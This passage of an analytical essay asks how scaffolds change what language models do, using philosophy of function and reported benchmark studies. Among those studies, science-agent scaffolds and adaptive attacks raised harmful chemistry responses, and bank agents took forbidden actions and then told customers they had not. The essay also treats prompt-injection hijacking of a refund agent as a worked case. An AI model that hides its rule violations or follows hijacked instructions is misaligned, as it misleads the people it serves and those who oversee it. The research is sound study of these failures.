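An agent rarely finishes a job with a single output. Suppose that settling a refund takes ten steps, that each step succeeds 98% of the time, that the steps fail independently and that one failure spoils the result. The probability that all ten succeed is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

So about 183 of 1,000 requests would go wrong at some step, although a test of any single step would find only 20 errors in 1,000. To get all ten steps right 98% of the time, the shop would need each step to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

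Real agents can do better or worse than this. If the errors all have the same cause, such as a rule that the network applies wrongly at every step for the same few customers, they will fall on the same requests, and in the extreme case 98% of requests go through without any error. If the scaffold detects and repairs half of the errors at each step, the success rate rises to 99% per step and about 90% for all ten. An early mistake may also cause later ones. This doesn't lower the 82%, since those requests have already failed, but it can make the failure more serious.

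None of this requires different weights, but a network that is good enough for the ticket sorter may not be good enough for the agent, because the agent works only if the network is right ten times in a row.

### Other inputs bring out other dispositions

The saved file of outputs was a simplification. The agent's second input contains the result of its first action, so its input changes from step to step. Hardly anyone would give an agent the ticket sorter's prompt, either.

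Sugar dissolves in water and browns in a hot pan, and which disposition we see depends on what we do with it. Similarly, a model's weights fix a probability for every possible next token after every input the network can take, including inputs nobody has tried. A new scaffold doesn't add to these dispositions, but it may supply the conditions for one that never appeared under the old scaffold.

So the shop can't assume that the agent will make the same 20 errors as the ticket sorter. In the invented example, the wrong REFUND outputs might fall to 8 if the agent's input includes the order record with the delivery date, or rise to 35 if customers can argue with the agent over several messages. The agent would then make that many wrong payments, and the shop couldn't have predicted either number from its test of the ticket sorter.

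A scaffold sometimes changes the input in ways its users don't expect. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested a scaffold that splits a question among several calls and found that it dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, so the model was answering a different question.

A change that seems to affect only $u$ can eventually change the inputs too. Once customers discover that a certain output triggers an automatic payment, some of them will write whatever is most likely to produce it. The requests will then be different even though the prompt template is the same, so the comparison of 0, 5 and 20 wrong payments would probably hold only for a short trial.

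The same weights can also have two functions within one system. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that check ongoing conversations for misuse. If a classifier detects an attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions to the input of the model answering the user or, in a few cases, stop it from replying. If the classifier and the answering model had the same weights and differed only in their prompts, one copy would have the function of detecting misuse and the other of answering the user.

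But the classifiers don't always have the same weights as the model they check. Anthropic calls them "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models". Fine-tuning is further training, which changes a model's weights, whereas prompting changes only its input.

### Retraining makes a different part

OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to moderate online content is an early example of both. As OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) explains, experts write a content policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then receives the policy in its input and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. The experts look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for its reasoning and clarify the policy where it is ambiguous. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI said that GPT-4 cut the cycle of developing a policy, labelling examples and gathering human feedback from months to hours.

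The weights have stayed the same up to this point. GPT-4 has two functions in the process, since it applies the policy by assigning labels, and the differences between its labels and the experts' help the experts find weaknesses in the policy.

For platforms with a lot of content, OpenAI also suggests optionally training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. The smaller model then moderates the platform, and GPT-4 may never process any of the posts that the smaller model classifies. GPT-4's function is to help produce the moderator, so this is not a case of GPT-4 taking on a new role on the platform.

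The gpt-oss-safeguard models are a more recent example of retraining. OpenAI made them by further training its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, to apply a written policy to content. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models before and after this training. In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to give the right label under each one.

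| Model | Right under all policies |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, before retraining | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, after retraining | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before retraining | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, after retraining | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a general model | 43.2% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal classifier | 52.2% |

The retrained models are clearly better on this test, which OpenAI designed and ran itself. The improvement is smaller on ToxicChat, a public test based on messages to a chatbot. The larger model's F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses toxic messages or flags harmless ones, rose from 76.7% to 79.3% on that test. The general model gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0%. So a model can work as a classifier without being trained for that specific job, and sometimes does better than a model that was.

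OpenAI recommends the retrained models only for classification and the original ones for talking to users. It tested the retrained models in chat anyway, because anyone who downloads them can use them as chatbots. Some results were better than the original models' and others were worse. The larger model's score for keeping its system prompt secret from users who tried to extract it rose from 0.832 to 0.993, but its score for obeying an instruction not to output a certain phrase when a user tried to trick it into doing so fell from 0.912 to 0.807. In a set of difficult conversations, the share of acceptable outputs fell from 0.950 to 0.864 for users who express an intention to harm themselves, and rose from 0.888 to 0.925 for personal data.

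These differences are in $f$ itself. OpenAI trained the models to classify, and that training changed the same weights that produce replies in a chat. A developer who replaces gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b in a chatbot and changes nothing else has therefore put a different part in the same place. The new part's function is still to produce replies, because that is what it contributes to the chatbot, even though OpenAI advises against this use.

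## How much do scaffolds change what a model can do and how it behaves?

The refund example used invented numbers, but researchers have tested real models in several scaffolds each. The differences in results range from zero to 80 percentage points.

Nobody retrained a model in any of these comparisons. When a result changes, the scaffold must have changed the network's inputs or how its outputs are used, unless the change is in the test itself. For example, a scoring program that checks for the letter B may give no credit for a correct answer written in full sentences.

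### What reaches the model from one move to the next

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

The organisation that runs the test gave OpenAI's flagship model two very different scores on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. These two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but there is a large gap at every setting:

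| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Before each move, a model like Astra produces reasoning that the user doesn't see. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and, like Codex, replaces a long conversation with a shorter substitute. The network's function in both systems is to select the next move, but it gets different inputs.

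OpenAI had already tested the effect of these inputs on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

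OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model didn't cause a low score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion. Neither test separates the effects of the two settings. In the bottom row of the table, reasoning effort is set to none, so there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the gap is still more than 61 points. How the adapter handles the rest of the conversation may therefore matter a lot.

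The games and the scoring rule are the same in both columns, so measurement format can't easily explain the gap. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every provider's model the same interface, and because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. But OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. On Cummins's account, the two figures describe capacities of different containing systems, so both can be correct.

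In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is a very large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets mistakenly compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which lets the model run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model first wrote a program for finding its way, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. The scaffold changed how the model's outputs were used. Text that would only have been a note in the Standard harness ran as a program, and the results became new input. ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs with human ones because its human testers could not run code.

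### Plans, error messages and stop rules

Researchers have also varied the scaffold on work more ordinary than a puzzle game without instructions. These studies build on SWE-agent (2024), which *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) credits with treating the interface between a model and a computer as something to design in its own right.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of the research a general assistant might do, such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace registered the predictions and methods in advance. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and calling external tools in a simple loop. In the three-role scaffold, separate calls to the same model plan the task, carry out the steps and rate the progress. In the planner-executor scaffold, one call writes a plan and a fresh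 call carries it out.

The biggest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Starace treats 28 points as the corrected figure, but the fault occurred when the model tried to fetch a web page and got an error, so the excluded attempts may have been harder than the rest. The true effect could well lie between the two figures.

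Different tools may also explain part of the gap. ReAct had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search program, and it had no text editor. The other two had identical tools, and Opus gained about the same amount from each, as we would expect if the tools made most of the difference and the division into roles made little.

The planner-executor and three-role scaffolds have identical tools, so comparing them tells us more about the effect of how the calls are organised. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86% of the harder questions right with the planner-executor scaffold and 75% with the three-role one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got only 23% of the *easier* questions right with the planner-executor scaffold, clearly worse than with either of the others. Organisation therefore seems to matter, though not in the same way for every model. The official scoring program checked the final answers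 in all three scaffolds, so a change of answer format is unlikely to explain these differences. The input did change, because a network that receives a finished plan starts from different text.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was wrong on the harder questions, where Opus gained more than the two smaller Claude models, though GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points.

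In the three-role scaffold, the same weights have three functions. The rater's function is to detect faulty work and send it back. This may be why runs that had a tool error on the harder questions still reached the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 38% under ReAct, but Starace didn't test that explanation.

#### When the better model depends on the scaffold

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. One benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4, consists of difficult command-line jobs. These are the numbers of jobs, out of 63, that two leading models completed:

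| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude scores 5 jobs higher than GPT in OpenHands and 19 lower in PI. Only one attempt per job counted, so the scores partly reflect luck. If we treat the jobs as independent, the difference between two scores in the table has a standard error of 5 to 6 jobs. Claude's lead in OpenHands could therefore easily be chance, but GPT's lead in PI almost certainly isn't. We can still be fairly confident that the gap between the models depends on the scaffold.

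The settings also didn't fully match. Every scaffold requested "high" reasoning effort, but that may not produce the same amount of reasoning in each. Li and colleagues also raised OpenHands' limits on input and output length.

They also examined 192 responses to errors, and in 180 of them the model began the repair without prompting from the scaffold. The scaffold mattered because it determined whether a usable error message came back. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 runs a command never finished. The network was presumably just as able to fix these problems, but it got no input about them.

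OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures. This stop rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which repeatedly requested an edit without including the text to insert. On one job, the rule ended the run after Kimi had completed a design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. The scaffolds used the model's outputs differently, with OpenHands ending the run after repeated malformed requests and the others letting the model try again.

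openJiuwen gave Kimi its best score on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. But no scaffold was best for every model, and a company's own product wasn't reliably the best home for its model. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score. Nor did Li and colleagues find that spending more reliably helped. On Terminal-Bench 4, Astra did better in PI at $4.66 per job than in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

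#### Refusing to accept that the job is done

Small models may depend on their scaffolds even more. Wang and Huang built Mingbird, a scaffold for models that run on an ordinary computer. A model with about two billion weights scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. Wang and Huang developed both Mingbird and the tasks, so we should treat the size of the difference with caution. In the other scaffolds, the model usually failed by stopping early, with 53 of its 54 runs ending within two minutes even though they had at least ninety minutes available.

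Wang and Huang isolated part of the cause in a narrower experiment. When a model's output reports that a job is finished, Mingbird checks the working folder and rejects the report if, say, a requested file is missing. Switching off five of the six mechanisms that act at this point lowered the average score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246) on 18 tasks not used in designing Mingbird.

They also tried putting the same instruction in the task description, but telling the model to check its work didn't close the gap. The scaffold had to treat "finished" in the model's output as a claim to test instead of a signal to stop. The score depends on checks of the files, not on how the final message reads, so it is hard to attribute this result to answer format.

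### Comparisons that find little or nothing

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three scaffolds, including Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, on seven models. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds completed about the same number of tasks. On the larger set of tasks, the average differences between scaffolds were within 2 points, and eight of the twelve differences for individual models were within 5 points.

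Part of this null result comes from averaging across models. Each scaffold was best for two of the models, and Claude Code tied with mini-SWE-agent on the seventh. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that no scaffold suits every model. But most differences within a single model were also small, which suggests that scaffolds don't always matter as much as they did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Once a scaffold reliably returns results and error messages, further refinements may add little on ordinary tasks.

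A specialised scaffold doesn't necessarily help either. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested eight models on 160 accounting tasks, each in a plain loop and in a scaffold built for accounting. After correction for the number of comparisons, only Grok 4.5 gained reliably, by 7.5 points. The other models may have had gains too small for the test to detect.

The test format alone can also change results. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" for the program that runs a benchmark, tested 12 models on the same 3,679 questions in 26 configurations. These differed in details such as whether the answer options had plain or bracketed letters. Four different models came first in at least one configuration. For one pair of models, the difference in accuracy disappeared when the analysis excluded questions whose answers depended on the configuration. Adding brackets changes a model's input,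 but few people would say that it gives the model a new ability. A reversal in a ranking is therefore weak evidence about scaffolds unless we know that the test stayed the same.

### Safety scores and the missing answer options

The same problem affects tests of behavior. Gringras tested six models: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered questions directly and in three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

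The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth benchmark tests for sycophancy, in this case agreeing with opinions because the user holds them. All but the refusal test use multiple-choice questions.

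The ReAct scaffold had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function limited to the question text. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticised the first answer, and the first agent could then revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold prompted the model to split each question into smaller ones, sent these to separate "worker" calls and combined the results in a final call.

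| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Gringras decided in advance to treat results less than 2 points apart as practically equivalent. ReAct and multi-agent both meet this criterion, but map-reduce doesn't, since the 95% interval for its fall is 6.4 to 8.1 points.

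#### What happened in map-reduce

The workers usually received a smaller question without the answer options, while the final call still had the full question. Gringras recorded the inputs of 150 map-reduce runs and found markers of answer options in 75 of the inputs to the step that splits the question, but in at most 5 inputs at any worker position.

Gringras then added the options to every worker's input, along with an instruction to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. These are the numbers of safe answers:

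| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options seem to explain nearly all of the fall in Opus's score and none of the fall in Llama's. The added instruction may have had its own effect, so the recovery may not be due to format alone. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the fall, since scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when Gringras asked models to reason at length but left the question intact.

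This is a change of inputs, and measurement format probably explains a good part of it. To test how much format can matter, Gringras gave five models 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Scores were higher on the open-ended versions, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version and Opus in the open-ended one. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps reflect both the question format and the scoring method.

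In the same experiment, Gringras tried a scaffold that gives every worker the whole question. With multiple-choice questions, this produced as many good answers as asking directly, 772 out of 1,100. With open-ended questions, the figures were 837 and 843. Splitting the work among several calls apparently does little harm if each call gets the full question.

#### Averages that hide opposite changes

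On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. But the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Opus, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose by 18.8 points for Llama, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The smaller questions may explain some of this. Many sycophancy questions begin with a user's description of their politics and values. When the model split a question, it sometimes copied these details into the smaller questions it gave the workers. Opus did this on about half of the questions and Llama on a quarter. When Opus copied the details, 18.7% of its answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. Gringras found this pattern after the experiment and calls it an association, since the questions on which the details were copied may have differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, the model's own output in one step changed its input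 in the next.

The multi-agent scaffold's small average effect also hides opposite changes. On BBQ passages that don't contain the answer, where the correct response is to say so, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. On passages that do contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

Gringras suspected that the critic's instructions were the cause, and tested three chains of four calls that differed only in their wording. The mildest wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The strictest wording about bias lowered accuracy in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. When the passage contained the answer, the models answered that nobody could tell 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4% with direct questions. The answer options were present throughout, so losing them can't explain the drop in accuracy. The instructions seem to have made the models too cautious.

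#### Does 0.5% mean that scaffolds hardly matter?

Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. It would be easy to conclude that scaffolds are unimportant, but the first number is small partly because of how the calculation works. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation is between individual questions. The four averages have a variance of about 0.00086. If 73.65% of all answers are safe, the total variance is $0.7365 \times 0.2635$, so the share that the averages explain is about

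$$\frac{0.00086}{0.7365 \times 0.2635} \approx 0.4\%$$

which is close to the published figure. Even if map-reduce had cut safe answers to 50%, this share would only have been about 6%. The calculation also lets Opus's loss and Llama's gain cancel out. The benchmarks explain more because their scores are so far apart, from 34% on sycophancy to 91% on BBQ when models answered directly.

The null result for ReAct is poor evidence about agents that take many steps, because about three quarters of the ReAct runs were single calls to the model with slightly different instructions. The scaffold called the model a second time only after a tool call, and just 3,517 of the 14,441 records with step counts contain a tool call.

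The experiment measures answers to questions, and none of the scaffolds could act on anything outside the conversation. Gringras built simple versions of them instead of testing commercial products, and used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to develop much of the software. The fall under map-reduce shrinks to 5.6 points when Gringras leaves Opus out. A scoring program that looked for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

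### From answers to actions

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) scored agents on their actions rather than their answers. Huyut simulated a bank with rules adapted from European Union law, such as a customer's right to withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. The agents could pay refunds, block cards and make transfers, and the simulation carried out every action they requested, including forbidden ones.

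Four models that anyone can download each worked in five scaffolds. In the *pipeline*, the bank's software looked up all the facts beforehand and the model returned one list of actions. The *tool loop* let the model look things up and act step by step. The other three scaffolds modified this loop. In one, the model had to search for the relevant rules instead of having the whole manual in its input. Another added a long, harmless customer history. The last had a reviewer, a separate call to the same model that could block any action or message. Each figure is the share of 156 cases in which the agent broke no rule and did everything it was required to do:

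| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Rule search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

The Qwen model did best of the four with a reviewer and worst when it had to search for the rules, a difference of 11.5 points. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the scaffold made no detectable difference. A formal test of whether models differ in how much they depend on their scaffolds gave a p-value of 0.07, which is only suggestive, so the paper's title goes further than its results.

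The reviewer changes how outputs are used by blocking bad requests before they become actions. It also gives the agent the reason for each block as new input. Rule violations fell from 9.6% of cases in the plain tool loop to 6.4%, and the agents didn't skip required actions more often, as Huyut had expected them to. Because the same weights serve as both agent and reviewer, the reviewer can share the agent's mistakes. On the 14-day rule, accuracy was 66.7% with or without the reviewer, and Huyut thinks both copies probably made the same mistake in counting days.

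The other modifications changed the inputs. When the search for rules failed to find a relevant section, agents broke the rules in 17.1% of cases, compared with 10.3% when it succeeded. The long customer history raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%.

Answer format is unlikely to explain these results, because Huyut's scoring program mainly read the record of executed actions. The conversations alone would have been misleading, since in 26% of the violations the agent did something forbidden and told the customer that it hadn't. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis using two language models as judges, with a human check.

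The difficulty of the cases matters too. In Huyut's first trial, which used a shorter manual and simpler cases, every scaffold scored between 97.3% and 100%, leaving little room for a difference. Huyut also cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that coding agents committed harmful violations at nearly identical rates in three different scaffolds.

#### Harmful requests to science agents

Much larger changes appear in Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*. They tested four OpenAI models on 50 requests for ways to make chemical compounds more harmful, first without a scaffold and then in five scaffolds built for scientific research. They tried each request three times and counted it as a success for the attacker if at least one response was harmful. The table gives the change, in percentage points, when they put the requests plainly and without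 any trick:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so small changes mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response to 2% of the requests without a scaffold and to 72% in DrugAgent. In STELLA, it gave harmful responses no more often than it did without a scaffold.

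GPT-6-Luna looks safe in every scaffold in this table. It did less well against an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewording a request based on the previous responses. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests without a scaffold and on 8% to 30% with one. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. But CACTUS lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 by 20 points, so adding a scaffold doesn't always make a model less safe. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once because of its cost.

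The way responses were measured is less likely to explain the difference here than in Gringras's map-reduce results, because the plain requests had the same wording with and without a scaffold, all responses were open-ended, and the same three judges assessed them. However, all three judges were copies of GPT-5.5, and they may have rated a science agent's responses as more harmful because they were longer or more technical. A scaffold that breaks down and produces no answer would also look safe, so Lee and colleagues report refusals separately.

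The results don't show which parts of the scaffolds caused the changes. The judges read only the responses, so running a program or calling a database could affect their judgments only by changing the network's next input or what the scaffold put in the final response. The most likely cause is therefore the network's inputs, perhaps instructions that present every request as legitimate research. Testing this would require removing one part of a scaffold at a time, as Wang and Huang did with Mingbird's final checks.

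## Is the account too permissive, and can anything malfunction on it?

Changing one part of a system at a time can show what that part contributes. Cummins called such contributions functions. Critics have objected that his account gives functions to clouds and lumps of dirt, denies them to defective hearts, and makes a part's function depend on what someone wants to explain.

### Clouds, dirt and a hijacked agent

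Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that on Cummins's definition, the function of clouds in the water cycle is arguably to produce rain, which fills streams and rivers and keeps the soil moist enough for plants to grow. She accepts that this is "their function in that cycle". But clouds have no purpose, so in another sense of the word they have no function. Millikan thinks Cummins is best read as defining what it is to function *as* something, as a rock can function as a paperweight.

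The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt helps to explain how the pipe controls the flow of liquid, so on this account it seems to have a function too.

Cummins can reply with his three measures of how much an analysis explains. The dirt scores poorly on them, because blocking a flow is neither much simpler than controlling a flow nor very different from it. The clouds score better. Evaporation, wind, condensation and rain are each simpler than keeping a valley's soil moist for years, and they have to happen in the right order and the right places. If all the rain fell at sea, the valley would dry out. So the measures don't exclude the clouds, but it isn't clear that they should. Millikan accepts the claim about the water cycle and denies only that it tells us what clouds are for.

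Some philosophers want a stricter definition. Davies counts an effect as a function only if it results from the organisation of a system with several levels and contributes to something the system can do. This excludes the heartbeat's shaking of the breastbone, for example. Boorse counts only contributions to a goal. Weber accepted the extra functions that the looser definition allows in a 2017 paper, arguing that most of them are merely unfamiliar and useless to talk about.

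Which of them is right matters more when an attacker hijacks an agent. Suppose the online shop's refund agent reads a message containing hidden instructions, follows them and pays the attacker. Does the network now have the function of serving the attacker?

None of the three measures clearly rules this out. The shop's agent uses the same parts in the same arrangement to pay honest customers, so an analysis of how the attacker gets paid explains about as much as one of how honest customers get paid. Davies's restriction doesn't help, because the hijacked agent has as many levels as before. Boorse's might, but we would first have to decide whether the agent has a goal and whether that goal is now the attacker's. Disputes over tools and agents are about nearly the same questions.

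We might instead say that hidden instructions don't count as a legitimate input. An analysis does have to specify its inputs, and Millikan explains this in *Biofunctions* with the example of a washing machine. You could turn the drum by hand, or pour in hot water from a bucket, and perhaps get clean clothes. An account of how the machine washes would normally leave this out, but nothing in the machine itself requires us to. If we leave it out because the manufacturer never intended it, we are relying on the machine's design, which Millikan says we may not do with a pure Cummins function. The shop can restrict its analysis to messages from honest customers, but that analysis won't explain the attack.

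I think, then, that we should accept the result.

Relative to an explanation of how the attacker gets paid, the network functions as the part that selects the payments. An investigator needs this description to distinguish the hijacking from a theft in which someone steals the payment program's password and the network plays no part. The description doesn't imply that the network's purpose is to pay attackers, or that it has taken the attacker's side.

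"Serving the attacker" is probably still a bad description of the function. Millikan argues that we should describe functions as generally as the explanation allows. An adding machine may return 237 one day and 257,000 the next, but both times it adds up the numbers someone has entered. Likewise, if the network selects whatever actions fit the instructions in its input, it does the same thing for the shop and for the attacker. It serves the attacker when the attacker wrote the instructions. By the same reasoning, serving the shop isn't the network's function in general either.

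We can test whether this description fits a particular network by putting the same sentence in the shop's own instructions and in a customer's message, and counting how often the agent obeys it in each place. If it obeys 97 times out of 100 in the shop's instructions and 95 in the customer's message, the network follows instructions almost regardless of where they come from. If it still obeys the shop 97 times but the customer only 4, the network's contribution includes telling the two sources apart, and a successful hijacking is one of the few cases where it doesn't.

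The account's permissiveness does little harm here as long as nobody treats a function as a purpose. Anyone who wants "the function of this model" to mean what the model ought to do will need a different account.

### Can a part have a function that it can't perform?

Millikan argues that a can opener that can't open cans still has the function of opening them, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. On Cummins's account, neither one can have the function Millikan gives it, because a part must be able to perform its function.

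The philosopher Karen Neander developed this objection in 1991 from the way biologists classify things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her point that biologists still call a malformed heart a heart, even if it lacks the parts it needs to pump. Neander thinks they are classifying it by its function, so it must have a kind of function that doesn't depend on being able to perform it. In later work, up to 2017, she also used the difference between working properly and malfunctioning to explain how a representation can be wrong, which would be relevant to a classifier because its labels can be false.

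We can put the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. A broken part has the function of $\phi$-ing.
2. It can't $\phi$.
3. Anything that has the function of $\phi$-ing can $\phi$.

Cummins and Davies both give up the first claim. Davies thinks we call a part broken only because similar parts have led us to expect something of it. Amundson and Lauder answer Neander's point about classification by noting that anatomists can recognise a malformed heart from its structure and ancestry, without mentioning functions.

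Their answer works well for language models. If a copying fault scrambles some of the weights and the network produces gibberish, an engineer can see that the file is a damaged copy by comparing its weights with the original's, without knowing what either file is for.

But giving up the first claim creates a problem. A canary with a broken wing can't fly, and neither can an ostrich. If neither bird's wing has the function of enabling flight, we seem to have no way to say that the canary's wing is malfunctioning and the ostrich's isn't.

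#### What a broken part could still do

Conley argues in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* that we can keep all three claims, because "can" leaves its conditions unstated. A doctor who says that a failing heart can't pump efficiently, but that the patient is curable, means that the heart can't pump efficiently without treatment but can with it. These are two different capacities, so she doesn't contradict herself.

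To make this precise, Conley separates three things. A capacity has *triggering conditions* $T$, which set it off, *basis conditions* $B$, which a thing must meet to have the capacity at all, and a result $M$. Two capacities are equivalent when

$$B_1 \cup T_1 = B_2 \cup T_2 \quad \text{and} \quad M_1 = M_2$$

Two capacities are equivalent if they need the same conditions overall and lead to the same result, even if they divide the conditions differently. For example, a rocket with fuel will launch if someone presses a button. An otherwise identical rocket with an empty tank will launch if someone fills the tank and presses the button. These capacities are equivalent, even though fuel is a basis condition for the first and a triggering condition for the second.

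Conley then ranks equivalent capacities. One ranks lower than another if its triggering conditions include all of the other's and at least one more. A part is dysfunctional if it has the function but even its highest-ranking capacity is below a chosen standard. Like the empty rocket, the failing heart needs something extra, in this case the right ratio of heart strength to blood pressure. It still has the function of pumping efficiently, because whether the body gets enough oxygen depends on that ratio.

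This seems better than saying that the broken part has no function, but Conley doesn't tell us how to choose the standard. It could come from what is statistically normal, from evolutionary history, from a designer's intentions or from what people want.

#### A classifier that mislabels

Suppose the shop's ticket sorter sends most angry refund requests to the complaints team. Out of 40 such tickets, it labels 14 correctly. The shop adds three worked examples of angry refund requests to the prompt, and the sorter now labels 37 correctly. (These numbers are invented.)

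The weights haven't changed, so the network could label these tickets all along, given the right input. If the standard is good labelling with the original prompt, the network is dysfunctional in Conley's sense, because it also needs the examples. If the standard is good labelling with the longer prompt, the network is fine and the fault was in the input builder. The experiment shows what the examples do, but not which prompt the shop should regard as normal.

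A single wrong label shows much less, because a sampler that draws at random will sometimes pick an unlikely label without anything having broken.

Conley's method also needs a limit when we apply it to networks. It makes more sense to hold the weights fixed and vary only the input and the surrounding software than to count retraining as another triggering condition. The method allows this, since it leaves the list of conditions to whoever applies it. A failing heart is still the same heart after drugs or surgery. If we treated retraining in the same way, a large network with random weights could sort tickets, because someone could train it to. We would then have to call it a dysfunctional ticket sorter if the shop installed it, and it could be a dysfunctional chess player somewhere else. With the weights fixed, the network may label some tickets wrongly whatever the prompt, and then sorting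 those tickets isn't one of its functions.

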